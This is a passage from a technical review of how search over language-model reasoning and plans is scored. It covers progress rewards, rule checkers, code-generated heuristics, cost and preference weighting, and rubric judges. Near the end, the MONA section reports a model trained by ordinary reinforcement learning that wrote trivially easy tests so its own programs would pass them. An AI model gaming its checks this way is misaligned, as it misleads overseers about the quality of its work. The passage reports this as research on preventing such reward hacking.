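The earlier example suggests why. A system that adds up values gives 1.80 (0.50 + 0.50 + 0.80) for restating the question twice before having the new idea, but only 0.80 for having the idea at once. The total progress is 0.30 in both cases.

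The theorem assumes accurate advantages and a nearly perfect search for the best policy, so it is consistent with the finding that some provers are much better than others. Under a prover that can solve anything, every step scores zero for progress until the policy commits to a wrong answer. The best policy is still the same, but a limited search has very little to guide it there.

### Cheaper labels and longer tasks in 2026

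Measured progress depends on which model, or policy, finishes the solution. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) argues that this is a fault because a step's correctness shouldn't depend on the policy. It reports that rollouts reward some wrong steps and penalise some correct ones, and it corrects the labels while accounting for reflection, where a model reviews its own work.

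The objection is sound for a scorer of correctness, but a scorer of progress is meant to depend on the policy, because the value of continuing from a step depends on what the search's own policy is likely to do next. Adjusting the labels to reflect correctness would improve error detection but could also remove information about which mistakes are worth continuing from.

Some of the new methods that need the least labelling go back to scoring correctness. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) aims to train a scorer without the usual labels for the first wrong step. It starts from a standard model in which the probability that the first error is at step 3 is the probability that steps 1 and 2 are correct times the probability that step 3 is wrong. With correctness scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, that is 0.9 × 0.8 × (1 − 0.3), or about 0.50. This saves labelling, but a correctness score can't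 show that a restatement is useless or that a slip is easy to repair.

Progress labels have also spread to software, as in the 2026 work on tests that expose bugs, but the effect of each action is harder to measure in longer tasks. If an agent starts with a 50% chance of success and succeeds after 100 actions, its total progress is 0.50, an average of only 0.005 per action. Near a 50% success rate, measuring an action's effect with a standard error of 0.005 would take about 20,000 rollouts at each point, before and after the action. If the system scores actions in groups of ten, the average change rises to 0.05, and about 200 rollouts at each point bring the standard error down to 0.05. The search then gets less detailed guidance, because a group's score doesn't show which of its ten actions helped.

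## 2023 to 2026: Writing task rules and task knowledge into the score

A trained scorer learns a task's rules from examples, and may learn them imperfectly. If someone can state a rule exactly, a program can check it at every step instead. The designer then has to decide how the result should affect the search.

### Filters, vetoes and penalties

In a small Blocksworld problem, block C is on top of block A, block B is on the table, and the goal is to have A on B. The legal plan takes four moves: lift C off A, put C on the table, pick up A and stack it on B. A language model might instead propose pulling A out from under C and stacking it on B. That takes only two moves, but the first is illegal because C is still on top of A.

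Suppose reaching the goal earns 10 points and each move subtracts 1, so the legal plan totals 6 and the illegal plan totals 8. Suppose also that the search correctly predicts these totals after the first move and keeps only the branch with the higher total.

| Treatment of the illegal move | Lift C first | Pull A out first | Surviving branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 6 | 8 | Illegal |
| Remove it before scoring | 6 | No score | Legal |
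| Multiply its score by zero | 6 | 0 | Legal |
| Subtract a penalty of 1 | 6 | 7 | Illegal |
| Subtract a penalty of 3 | 6 | 5 | Legal |

Removing illegal moves before scoring, as RAP does in Blocksworld, works whatever the scale of the scores. If a state has no legal moves, its branch ends.

Multiplying an illegal plan's score by zero reliably ranks it below legal plans only if their scores are positive. With five blocks on top of A, the legal plan takes 12 moves and totals −2, so the illegal plan ranks higher with 0. Log-probabilities have the same problem because they are never above zero. A score of zero also leaves an illegal branch among the candidates, so a beam search with more places than legal moves will keep it.

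A penalty must exceed what the search gains by breaking the rule. Here the illegal plan saves two moves, so a penalty of 3 is enough. With two blocks on top of A, the illegal plan saves four moves and wins again by 5 to 4. A designer who set the penalty using small towers would get illegal plans for taller ones.

Penalties are more useful than filters when the check is unreliable. If a checker wrongly rejects the only good move, a filter removes it permanently, while a penalty leaves it some chance of being chosen. For exact rules, Wei and colleagues describe symbolic limits on an agent's actions as a sound way to prune branches that takes little computation and complements learned scores.

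### Constraint checkers and the Game of 28

In *Breaking the Self-Evaluation Barrier*, Shao, You and colleagues (2025) combine a filter with a score based on the goals. In the Game of 24, their system, RNSP, extracts the numbers and the operator from the model's text. It discards a step if the numbers are not in the current state or the arithmetic is wrong.

To rank the remaining steps, RNSP stores a separate value for each requirement in the goal. When a search reaches the end of a solution, a checker measures how well the solution meets each requirement. Every state on the path then keeps the best result so far:

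$$v(s\mid p)\leftarrow\max\bigl(v(s\mid p),\,f(s_L,p)\bigr),\qquad \text{score}(s)=\min_{p}\,v(s\mid p)$$

Here, s is a state on the path, s_L is the final state, p is one requirement and f is the checker's result. Taking the minimum means a single unmet requirement keeps the score low.

However, the best results for different requirements can come from different solutions. Suppose one way of finishing a travel plan scores 1.0 for the budget and 0.2 for the traveller's choice of food, and another scores 0.3 and 1.0. The unfinished plan then gets 1.0 for each requirement and 1.0 overall, although neither way of finishing it meets both.

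Shao and colleagues also tested whether self-evaluation in Tree of Thoughts still works when the target changes from 24 to 28 or 30. The table gives the success rates for each system's top candidate.

| Model | Scoring | Game of 24 | Game of 28 | Game of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Self-evaluation | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | RNSP | 57% | 44% | 50% |
| GPT-4o mini | Self-evaluation | 28% | 0% | 26% |
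| GPT-4o mini | RNSP | 56% | 49% | 55% |
| GPT-4o | Self-evaluation | 81% | 47% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | RNSP | 77% | 43% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Self-evaluation | 86% | 36% | 66% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | RNSP | 93% | 56% | 70% |

Shao and colleagues suggest that the models' training data included so much online material about the Game of 24 that they had learned to judge that game in particular. The results for the two weaker models fit this explanation, since the performance of self-evaluation dropped sharply on the Game of 28, while RNSP still solved almost half the problems.

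The explanation is less convincing for the stronger models. GPT-4o's success rate was 34 points lower on the Game of 28 than on the Game of 24 with either kind of scoring, so something other than self-evaluation must have contributed. The new problems may have been harder, because Shao and colleagues generated them at random but took the Game of 24 problems from a website. The model may also have proposed worse steps for an unfamiliar target. With GPT-4o, self-evaluation beat RNSP on all three games, even though RNSP had learned from 100 practice problems for each game.

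The checker helped more in a task with a requirement that is easy to forget. The system had to choose the ten blocks with the highest total score from a set of 50 to 200, and its selection had to include one to three required colours. A selection missing a required colour scored zero. DeepSeek-V3 found the best possible selection in 8% of cases with Tree of Thoughts and in 72% with RNSP.

Travel planning remained difficult. The share of plans that met every constraint rose from 11% to 16% with DeepSeek-V3 and from 11% to 22% with GPT-4o mini. The plans had 21 to 49 steps, and some constraints, such as the total cost, depend on the whole trip.

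### Running programs and checking proofs

For code, the score can come from unit tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with the correct ones. Wei and colleagues give PG-TD and RethinkMCTS as examples of tree searches that use test results as rewards. PG-TD also uses the policy's probabilities to choose which branches to explore. RethinkMCTS adds self-evaluation to the test results and uses written feedback to revise reasoning steps that led to failure.

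A half-written program usually can't run, so the reward has to come from finished versions of it, as in the tree search by Chen, White and colleagues. For code, Wei and colleagues also recommend sending the maximum result back up the tree. This makes sense because the system can return the program that passed.

But passing a few tests doesn't prove that a program is correct. If the only test for a sorting program is that it turns [2, 1] into [1, 2], a program that reverses every list will pass, even though it turns [2, 3, 1] into [1, 3, 2].

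Proof assistants such as Lean, which check formal proofs, give a stronger guarantee because they accept a line only if it follows from what came before. Every accepted line is therefore feasible, but it may still be useless, like adding 5 to both sides of an equation. The search needs a second score to rank the valid lines. One option is a model's prediction of how many lines remain in the proof, which can serve as h in a best-first search, though without A*'s guarantee of finding the shortest proof.

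### Simulating a robot's actions

When a robot moves real objects, a physics simulator can test whether an action is possible. *Long-Horizon Multi-Object Rearrangement via Distilled Tree Search over Continuous Actions* (Saha, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes DISCO, a system that plans how to pack shelves and stack objects. It uses no language model. A policy trained on single pick-and-place actions proposes how to grasp an object and where to put it. A motion planner looks for a path for the arm, and the simulator carries out the action. DISCO discards infeasible actions and adds the others to an MCTS tree.

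The reward for each remaining action is the change it makes in a measure of progress that runs from 0 to 1, as in potential-based shaping. But an action that makes progress can still prevent success later. For example, a robot might place a cup in the middle of a tray and leave no room for the plates.

DISCO therefore also trains a value model. The training target for an action is the share of branches below it that end in success. In one stacking problem, only the plans that placed a pink mug first succeeded, because the mug had to support a later object. The search gave that action a value of 0.99 and the alternatives 0.75.

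To test the progress score alone, Saha and colleagues replaced MCTS with a beam search that ranked partial plans only by cumulative progress. On the shelf-packing problems used for training, the beam search solved 28% and DISCO solved all of them. They then trained a policy and a value model on the results of each search and tested these models on new problems without search. The models trained on beam search results solved 6.7% of the new problems, and those trained on DISCO results solved 80%. Replacing MCTS also changed how the search explored, so the progress score may not explain the whole gap.

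The method needs the simulator only during training, which took 47.7 hours of search for shelf packing. On a real robot, the trained model completed two of three shelf-packing trials and one of three table-clearing trials, while the original policy completed none. Saha and colleagues warn that the method depends on how closely the simulator matches reality, since an action that works only in simulation would pass the filter.

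### Writing the rules as code once

In Tree of Thoughts and RAP, the language model proposes and scores steps throughout the search. *Thought of Search* (Katz, Kokel and colleagues, 2024) instead has the model write two short programs before the search begins. One, the successor function, lists every state reachable in one legal step, and the other, the goal test, checks whether a state is a solution. An ordinary search algorithm then runs these programs without calling the model again.

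A shorter version of the work, *Planning with Language Models Through The Lens of Efficiency* (2024), compares how many model calls the two approaches need on the Game of 24. Tree of Thoughts expands up to 15 states and scores up to 45 new ones, which takes 60 calls per puzzle. The full set of 1,362 puzzles would take about 82,000 calls. VentureBeat's *AutoToS makes LLM planning fast, accurate and inexpensive* gives a figure of about 100,000.

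With the code approach, the open model DeepSeek-Coder-33B needed an average of two exchanges to write a correct successor function. The four starting numbers form six pairs, which allow up to 36 first steps. Each pair gives up to six results because order matters for subtraction and division. Each first step leaves three numbers and up to 18 second steps, and each second step leaves two numbers and up to six third steps. The whole tree has at most 1 + 36 + 648 + 3,888 = 4,573 states.

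A computer can search a tree of this size completely, so it doesn't need a desirability score. Katz and colleagues used breadth-first search, which examines all the states one step from the start, then all those two steps away, and so on. They ran it with five generated successor functions, and each time it solved all 1,361 solvable puzzles and showed that the remaining one had no solution. All 1,362 puzzles together took 3.6 to 6.9 seconds, about as long as one call to GPT-4. Tree of Thoughts had solved 74% of 100 harder puzzles with GPT-4.

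The model still needed some human help. Its first goal test checked only whether the first number was 24, so it would have accepted a state with 24 and 1 left over. The user asked how many numbers a goal state should contain, and the model corrected the code.

*Automating Thought of Search* (Cao, Katz and colleagues, 2026) replaces this human feedback with unit tests. The tests check whether the successor function is sound, meaning that every step it produces is legal, and complete, meaning that it produces every legal step. An unsound function can lead to an illegal plan, and an incomplete one can make the search miss the only solution.

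AutoToS first checks the goal test against known examples, such as the Game of 24 state with 24 and 1. It then runs a short search and looks for obvious violations, such as a step that doesn't leave exactly one number fewer. Finally, it checks whether the successor function produces a set of known legal steps. After each failure, the model receives the example that went wrong and rewrites the code.

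The table shows GPT-4o's results, averaged over five attempts. The accuracy columns give the share of problems the search solved with the code at each stage.

| Task | First code | After soundness tests | After completeness tests | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 70% | 90% | 100% | 3.4 |
| Blocksworld | 100% | 100% | 100% | 2.0 |
| Small crosswords | 40% | 60% | 100% | 5.8 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 76% | 93% | 93% | 2.2 |
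| PrOntoQA | 100% | 100% | 100% | 2.6 |

The number of calls is the total for the whole task, however many problems it contains. Cao and colleagues report 2.2 calls for the Game of 24 using the earlier method with a human expert, but VentureBeat attributes that figure to AutoToS.

These tasks suit the approach because their rules fit into a short program. Cao and colleagues also specify in advance how the program should represent a state, and they leave out large problems that need a heuristic. It is hard to write a function that lists every sensible sub-question for a school maths problem, so calling a model during the search is more useful there.

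### Writing the heuristic as code

Complete search soon becomes impractical as problems grow, so larger problems need a desirability score as well. In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) have a language model write this score as a Python function. The prompt includes the formal rules of the task, two example problems, heuristics for two other tasks and a list of common mistakes. The model writes 25 functions, and the system tests each one on training problems. It keeps the function that solves the most and uses it for every new problem of that kind.

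The function that DeepSeek-R1 wrote for Blocksworld adds 1 for each goal block that is misplaced, plus 2 for every block on top of it. In the example with C on A, block A is misplaced and has one block on top, so the estimate is 3, but the true number of moves is 4. The function can also overestimate, because if two misplaced blocks are in the same tower, it counts the blocks above both of them twice.

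In another task, Spanner, an agent walks along a one-way corridor, collects single-use spanners and tightens nuts at the end. If it walks past a spanner it needs, it can't go back. DeepSeek-R1 wrote a heuristic that assigns the nearest available spanner to each nut and adds a large penalty to the estimate for any nut without one. The penalty discourages steps that are legal but make the goal unreachable. The heuristic solved 70 of the 90 Spanner problems, while each of the traditional heuristics in the comparison solved 30.

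Corrêa and colleagues tested the method on 720 problems from eight tasks. They used greedy best-first search, which always expands the state with the lowest estimate. They mainly compared the method with FF, a widely used heuristic that solves a simpler version of the problem in which actions never make a fact false. In that version, for example, the arm still counts as empty after it picks up a block.

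| Heuristic | Planner | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | Python | 120 |
| FF | Python | 243 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Python | 283 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Python | 305 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Python | 373 |
| FF | C++ | 295 |
| Best traditional heuristic | C++ | 324 |
| Trained for each task | C++ | 371 |

DeepSeek-R1's heuristics did best overall, even though they ran in a much slower planner than the C++ heuristics did. On Floortile, however, they solved only four problems, while FF in the same planner solved ten. On Rovers and Sokoban, they guided the search less well than FF but took less time to compute, which largely made up for the weaker guidance.

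DeepSeek-R1 wrote 200 heuristics for about $6, or 77 cents per task, which is less than one cent for each of 90 test problems. By comparison, calling a model for each of 10,000 states at a tenth of a cent per call would cost $10 for a single problem. The method also still works when some of the code is bad. DeepSeek-R1 wrote some functions (8.5%) that crashed on every training problem, and the system chose others instead.

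An inaccurate heuristic can't make the planner return an illegal plan, because the planner applies the rules separately. It usually only slows the search, but if it gives a solvable state an infinite estimate, the planner may discard that state as a dead end. The prompt includes this error in its list of common mistakes.

*Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics* (2025) applies the idea to numeric planning, where states include quantities. Corrêa and colleagues point out that this method generates new heuristics for each problem, so the work required grows with the number of problems.

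In *LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning*, Gestrin and Seipp (2026) extended the approach by looking for heuristics that work on any planning task. Language models repeatedly rewrote C++ heuristics, and the system kept the best of several different types. Each program's score combined the number of training problems it solved with how fast it solved them. On eight unseen tasks, the best program solved more problems than the strongest heuristic designed by people. One run cost $16 to $33 on average, depending on how much the models reasoned.

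Gestrin and Seipp note that the strongest language models can now solve difficult planning problems directly. They consider this suitable for one-off problems that don't need a formal guarantee. Code is better when there are many similar problems or when the plan must be correct.

In *LLM-Evolved Pattern Generators for Optimal Classical Planning*, Phung, Drexler and colleagues (2026) use an LLM to evolve programs that produce admissible heuristics, so A* still finds the cheapest plan. The programs choose small sets of facts, called patterns, and the planner solves a simplified problem that ignores all other facts. Ignoring facts cannot make the goal harder to reach, so the exact cost of the simplified problem never exceeds the true cost, which makes it an admissible estimate.

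Adding the costs from several patterns could still give too high an estimate, because the same action might count more than once. The planner therefore divides each action's cost among the patterns, so a move that costs 1 might count as 0.6 in one pattern and 0.4 in another. The language model affects only which patterns the planner uses, so a poor choice makes the estimate less informative but still admissible.

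To compare candidate programs, Phung and colleagues multiply by zero in a way that avoids the problem with negative totals. For each training problem, the score is:

$$S=S_{\text{valid}}\,(1+S_{\text{exp}}+S_{\text{time}})$$

S_valid is 1 if the patterns stay within fixed limits on number and size, and 0 otherwise. The other two terms are higher when the planner expands fewer states and finishes sooner, and both are 0 if it fails to solve the problem. Because of the added 1, valid patterns still score higher than invalid ones even when the planner fails. The resulting heuristics matched or beat the best existing method on four of seven tasks.

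### When rules are incomplete or wrong

A checker enforces only the rules someone has written down. A travel checker that adds up prices and matches types of food but has no rule about distance will accept a plan with lunch and dinner in towns six hours apart.

Even an exact rule may not apply to a partial solution. A budget is easy to enforce early if costs can only rise, because a trip that is already too expensive can't become affordable. But a selection that must include a red block can still meet that requirement after seven of ten choices without one. The checker can reject it only when too few choices are left, for example when two required colours are missing and one choice remains. Until then, the search needs an estimate of how likely the partial solution is to succeed.

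Language models also make mistakes when they write rules as code, and Cao and colleagues describe several. In Blocksworld, code from three of the models did not check that the arm was empty before lifting a block off another. If the arm was already holding a block, that block disappeared from the state. In the Game of 24, some code removed every copy of a number after using it once. Given 1, 1, 4 and 6, adding 1 and 4 left 5 and 6 instead of 1, 5 and 6.

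Unit tests found many of these errors, but not all. In Sokoban, Llama 3.1 70B wrote code that let the player push a box into a square that already contained another box. The code passed the basic tests but solved none of the problems correctly. An additional test that no two objects share a square would have exposed the error.

A rule can also be too strict. In the crosswords, the same model wrote code that accepted a word in the third column only if it was third in the list of possible answers for that column. An independent check of the final plan can catch an illegal step, but it can't reveal a solution that a rule wrongly excluded from the search.

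## 2023 to 2026: Writing costs and preferences into the score

A rule checker can reject illegal steps, but it often leaves several legal ones. For example, a traveller might be able to reach the same town by plane or by train. To choose between them, the search needs a score that reflects what the traveller wants and what they would give up to get it.

### A $300 flight or a $120 train

Suppose step A is a flight that scores 0.76 for how well it suits the traveller and costs $300, while step B is a train that scores 0.54 and costs $120. A weighted sum subtracts a penalty of λ for every $100, so A totals 0.76 − 3λ and B totals 0.54 − 1.2λ. The totals are equal when 1.8λ = 0.22, or λ ≈ 0.12. The search selects the flight when λ is below this value and the train when λ is above it.

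The weight λ sets the exchange rate between money and score, so at λ = 0.12 the traveller would pay $100 to raise the score by 0.12. In a weighted sum, this rate stays the same even if the next $100 is the last in the traveller's account. *Preference Orchestrator* (2025) describes a weighted sum, with non-negative weights that add up to one, as the typical way to combine several reward models.

Now add step C, a connecting flight that scores 0.64 and costs $220.

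| Step | Score | Cost | Total, λ = 0.05 | Total, λ = 0.12 | Total, λ = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, direct flight | 0.76 | $300 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| B, train | 0.54 | $120 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| C, connecting flight | 0.64 | $220 | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.20 |

No value of λ gives C the highest score, because C outscores A only if λ is above 0.15 and outscores B only if λ is below 0.10. But C is a sensible compromise, and a traveller who refuses to spend more than $250 would choose it.

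That limit is a threshold, like the hard constraints in the previous section. Spending $250 passes and spending $251 fails, and there is no extra credit for spending less than the limit.

A strict priority order ranks steps by the most important objective and uses the next one only to break ties. If suitability comes first, the search books the direct flight even if the train scores 0.75. If cost comes first, it books the train even if the flight costs only a dollar more. This assumes that no gain in the second objective can make up for any loss in the first. When the first score is an estimate with several decimal places, exact ties are so rare that the second objective hardly ever matters.

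Priority orders work better when the first objective is a yes-or-no question. *RubricSearch* (2026) uses this kind of order to train agents that search for facts. An answer earns partial credit for each requested fact it gets right. An optional bonus rewards using fewer resources, but it compares only answers that are completely correct and in a valid format, so an agent can't earn it by giving up early to save searches.

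A limit on each step is not enough to keep a whole task within budget, because spending on one step leaves less for the others. A $300 flight fits a $500 trip budget but leaves only $200 for the hotel. *Spend Less, Reason Better* (2026) handles a similar problem by including the remaining budget in the state. Its budget covers the agent's own tool calls and output tokens. *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also sets a hard limit, but gives each tool its own price per call.

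Risk can enter the score in the same three ways. If the connecting flight has a 5% chance of leaving the traveller stranded overnight with a $400 hotel bill, the expected extra cost is $20, which lowers the total by only 0.024 at λ = 0.12. A traveller going to a wedding might prefer a threshold on the chance of arriving late, because the average cost doesn't show how bad the rare outcome would be.

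Designers usually set the weights by hand, but a user's choices can narrow them down. If the traveller picks the train over the direct flight, λ must be above 0.12. If they then pay $60 extra for a room that scores 0.12 higher, λ must be below 0.20. These bounds hold only if the scores keep the same scale. Suppose a new scorer gives the flight 0.67 and the train 0.62. The flight still scores higher, but the choice now flips at a λ of about 0.03, so a λ of 0.10 now selects the train instead of the flight.

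### AlphaLLM: three critics with equal weights

Tian, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Self-Improvement of LLMs via Imagination, Searching, and Criticizing*, combine three trained scorers to guide MCTS. Their system, AlphaLLM, gives each state s the score:

$$\text{score}(s)=\beta_1\,v(s)+\beta_2\,\text{PRM}(s)+\beta_3\,\mathbb{E}\left[\text{ORM}(\tau)\right]$$

Here v is a learned value, PRM rates the latest step, and ORM rates complete solutions τ that a small, fast model writes from the current state. The last term averages the ORM ratings over several of these rollouts. In the experiments all three weights are 1.

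The critics make different kinds of errors. Tian and colleagues found that the value model had better precision and calibration, while the process reward model (PRM) had better recall. However, all three critics learned from the same solutions, labelled by whether the final answer was right, and a step counted as good for the PRM if its estimated value was high enough. Adding their scores is therefore closer to combining three estimates of likely success than to trading off different goals, such as accuracy and cost.

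With only the value model, the search solved 84.9% of GSM8K problems. Adding the PRM raised this to 85.9%, and then adding the outcome reward model (ORM) raised it to 86.5%. On a test set of about 1,300 problems, these gains are roughly 13 and 8 problems, so either could be due to chance. Giving the ORM tools helped more than adding another critic. Accuracy on MATH was 38.8% when the ORM had no tools and at least 44.1% when it could check solutions with tools such as a Python algebra library.

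Zhang and colleagues, who built ReST-MCTS\*, argue that extra critics are unnecessary if a single value already reflects both correctness and the remaining distance. Wei and colleagues see combined scores as less simple but more robust, and suggest cost-sensitive scores for agents. Neither argument settles how to choose the weights. Critics with equal weights have equal influence only if their scores have similar ranges, so SC-MCTS\* rescales its signals.

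### ToolChain\*: a cost that isn't money

An agent that books trips or edits spreadsheets acts by calling APIs, the commands through which one program uses another. *ToolChain\** (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) treats each call as a step and searches for a good sequence with a version of A\*. At each turn, the language model proposes several possible next calls for the plan with the lowest f = g + h.

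The cost so far, g, adds up a cost for each call:

$$g(n)=\sum_i (1-m_i)^{\alpha}\,(1-c_i)^{1-\alpha}$$

The memory score m is high if the plan up to that call resembles a plan that worked before, and c is the share of the model's samples that contain the call. The estimate of the remaining cost, h, combines two more scores in the same way. One is based on how late similar calls came in past plans. The other is the share of the full plan already complete, after the model generates the remaining steps.

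ToolChain\* multiplies how far each score falls below 1, so one high score can bring a call's cost close to zero. With α = 0.5, a call with a memory score of 0.96 has a cost of 0.19 even if only 10% of the samples proposed it, while a call that scores 0.6 on both measures has a cost of 0.40. Reasoning via Planning also uses a weighted geometric mean, but of the scores themselves, so one low score pulls the result down.

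With GPT-3.5, ToolChain\* completed an average of 68.5% of tasks across four tool-use settings, compared with 64.8% for MCTS and 59.9% for the better version of Tree of Thoughts. With GPT-4, it beat MCTS by 2.6 points. It was also several times faster than MCTS, which simulates each plan step by step. Removing h lowered the GPT-3.5 average to 62.3%. Removing g lowered it to 40.3%, because the search then favoured the shortest plans, whether or not they were correct.

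None of these terms includes a price. ToolChain\* gives a better score to a familiar $300 booking than to an unfamiliar free one. To make it save money, a designer would have to add prices to g and an estimate of future spending to h. Unlike a language model's guess, that estimate could be admissible. If the trip still needs a hotel and the cheapest room costs $80, an estimate of $80 can't exceed the remaining cost.

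### Judging tool calls

*ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether scorers can recognise the right tool call. Each of its 984 cases contains the conversation so far, descriptions of the tools, a correct action and a plausible wrong one. Some wrong actions come from a model that departed from a correct trace at one step, and others are the first mistake in a complete attempt that failed. Three language models checked the labels, and people reviewed some of the disputed cases. In a sample of 100 cases the models had checked, people agreed with the result 96% of the time.

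In one case, an agent has to copy files into a backup folder with a tool that only accepts files in the current folder. The right action is to change folders first, but the wrong one, copying the files by their full paths, also looks reasonable.

The table shows how often each scorer picked the correct action. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Scorer | GTA | ToolTalk | BFCL | ToolSandbox | Average |
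|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.3% | 82.5% | 44.1% | 83.7% | 74.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.5% | 93.0% | 45.9% | 70.0% | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 63.5% | 66.2% | 30.1% | 37.8% | 49.4% |
| Math-Shepherd | 59.3% | 33.6% | 53.0% | 57.7% | 50.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 29.7% | 69.4% | 36.9% | 67.0% | 50.8% |
| ToolPRM-GRPO | 84.7% | 73.3% | 86.4% | 70.0% | 78.6% |

The PRMs built for mathematics or web browsing averaged between 49% and 53%, so skill at checking equations did not carry over to tool calls. ToolPRM-GRPO is Qwen3-4B trained on tool calls, partly with reinforcement learning that rewarded it for picking the right action.

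ToolPRM-GRPO ranks first only because of its results on BFCL, one of the two collections that supplied its training data. GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both did better than it on GTA and ToolTalk, which were not in its training data. Those two models also helped check the labels, so it is hard to explain why they chose the labelled action less than half the time on BFCL. ToolPRM-GRPO may partly have learned how BFCL was labelled.

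Li and colleagues also used the scorers for best-of-8 selection on GTA and BFCL. Scorers with higher benchmark accuracy brought larger gains, and those below 50% often gave worse results than using no scorer. The benchmark therefore helps identify which scorers can help an agent avoid mistakes. But each of its cases has one right and one wrong action, so the benchmark doesn't test a choice like the one between the flight and the train, where both calls would work.

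### Steering text towards one person's preferences

The flight's score could itself be a weighted sum. Suppose the flight rates 0.9 for speed and 0.2 for scenery, and the train rates 0.5 and 0.7. A traveller who weights speed at 0.8 and scenery at 0.2 scores the flight at 0.76 and the train at 0.54. Another traveller with the weights reversed scores the flight at 0.34 and the train at 0.66, and takes the train even if price doesn't matter.

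Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *PAD*, apply this idea to text, one token at a time:

$$R(p,s,a)=w_p\cdot\phi(s,a)$$

The features φ describe what token a would add to the text s, such as expertise or brevity, and the weights w_p depend on the user's preference p. The reward is a weighted sum of these features, so the expected total of later rewards is also a weighted sum. The system can therefore learn the features once and change only the weights for a new user. While writing, it scores the language model's most likely next tokens and combines each score with the model's probability for that token.

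Chen and colleagues prove a limit on how far the results for a new preference can fall short of the best possible. The limit grows with the distance between the new preference's weights and the closest weights the system has already handled. The proof assumes that the features can express the preference. For example, the weights can't penalize condescending text unless some feature reflects whether the text sounds condescending.

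Later systems differ mainly in how they supply these rewards. *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (2026) uses a separate token-level reward model for each objective, and the user sets the relative importance of the objectives. *MATO* (2026) notes that training such models for each new preference is resource-intensive, and instead uses objectives written in plain language, such as "use concise language". *UniARM* (2026) trains one reward model that takes the mixture of preferences as an input.

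Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *REAR*, need no reward model. They compute how likely the language model is to write a response y to a question x, with and without the user's preference p in the prompt. Without discounting, their score is equivalent to:

$$S(y)=\log\pi(y\mid x)+k\left[\log\pi(y\mid x,p)-\log\pi(y\mid x)\right]$$

The first term measures how well the response fits the question, and the bracketed term measures how much the preference raises or lowers the response's likelihood. With k = 1, the score is the ordinary likelihood of the response given both the question and the preference.

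In their example, a user wants enjoyable ways to study maths but dislikes games. Suppose a response about games has a log-probability of −20 without the preference and −22 with it, while one about a study group has −24 without it and −23 with it. With k = 1, the games response scores higher, at −22 against −23. With k = 20, it scores −60 and the study group response scores −4. The study group response scores higher once k exceeds about 1.3.

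The score also works on partial responses, so it can guide a tree search. The next table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on PrefEval, a test of whether a model respects preferences from earlier in a conversation. The first column is based on a language model's ratings, and the second on multiple-choice questions.

| Method | Stated preference | Preference to infer, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
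| One response | 67.0 | 71.5 |
| Best of 16, model judges itself | 69.0 | 74.7 |
| Best of 16, REAR | 74.1 | 78.2 |
| Tree search, REAR | 77.7 | 78.6 |

Performance rose and then fell as the weight k increased, because a very large k favours responses that fit the preference but don't address the question. Values from 3 to 50 gave similar results, and a search on separate validation data nearly always selected 20, which is better evidence than most designers offer for their weights.

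The score still depends on the model detecting the preference. With five unrelated exchanges between the preference and the question, the tree search scored 33.4 and a single response scored 13.3. With 100 exchanges, they scored 7.2 and 4.0. REAR helped at both lengths, but it helped less at 100 exchanges because it could do little to strengthen a preference that the model barely detected.

### Written criteria and human approval

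A rubric, which is a written list of criteria with a score for each, lets a designer state what makes a step good without first collecting thousands of labels. *HaPRL* (2026) uses one for agents that search through images. A judge model gives separate scores for following the question, gathering evidence, making progress, using tools properly and explaining clearly. Evidence has a weight of 0.30 in general searches and 0.40 when the task is to read text in the image. A program computes the weighted total, so arithmetic errors by the judge can't change the reward.

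Han, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-TRACE*, include costs in a score for software repairs:

$$S=\lambda_1\Delta_{\text{test}}+\lambda_2\Delta_{\text{scope}}+\lambda_3\Delta_{\text{patch}}+\lambda_4\Delta_{\text{info}}-\lambda_5C_{\text{tok}}-\lambda_6C_{\text{red}}$$

The four gains are for passing more tests, getting closer to the relevant code, editing it in the right direction and revealing useful information. The two penalties are for long actions and for repetition, such as reading the same file again. Computing this score requires the hidden solution, so Han and colleagues use it only to select short, successful traces for training. When the agent works on a new problem, a trained rubric model is used instead to discard weak actions at each step.

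A length penalty can easily be too strong. If an action earns a reward of 0.3 but uses 4,000 tokens at a penalty of 0.1 per thousand, its score is −0.1. An action that does nothing and uses almost no tokens scores about 0, so the search ranks it higher.

*ARCO* (2026) has a language model write criteria for every step of a finished trace and score each from −1 to +1. The steps' average scores must add up to the final reward. This prevents the model from giving every step of a failed trace a high score, but it can be unfair. If a four-step trace earns 0 and the first three steps each deserve 0.3, the last must get −0.9, even if its mistake is small.

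For search agents, *ARBOR* (2026) writes rubrics by comparing successful responses with failed ones and omits any behaviour that both share. Its criteria therefore describe what leads to success, not taste. The preference pairs in rStar-Math have the same limitation because they rank steps by likely success. *Co-ReAct* (2026) writes new criteria at each step and gives them to the agent before it acts, so they influence both which steps it proposes and how good those steps are.

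A person's approval can also serve as a desirability score, because it reflects how useful the person expects a step to be later. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) uses approval to train agents, without search. It scores each action by its immediate reward plus an overseer's judgement of its future usefulness, and ignores the rewards of later steps. In one experiment, a model first wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write tests that were correct but trivially easy, so its programs passed them but failed better, independent tests. With the same rewards, MONA's measured reward was lower, but its programs did better on the independent tests. In another task, the benefit disappeared when approval came from the outcomes of rollouts instead of a judgement of the action. The method also limits capability, because an agent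 won't learn a brilliant step that its overseer considers a mistake, such as the move by the Go program AlphaGo that baffled experts until the game was over.

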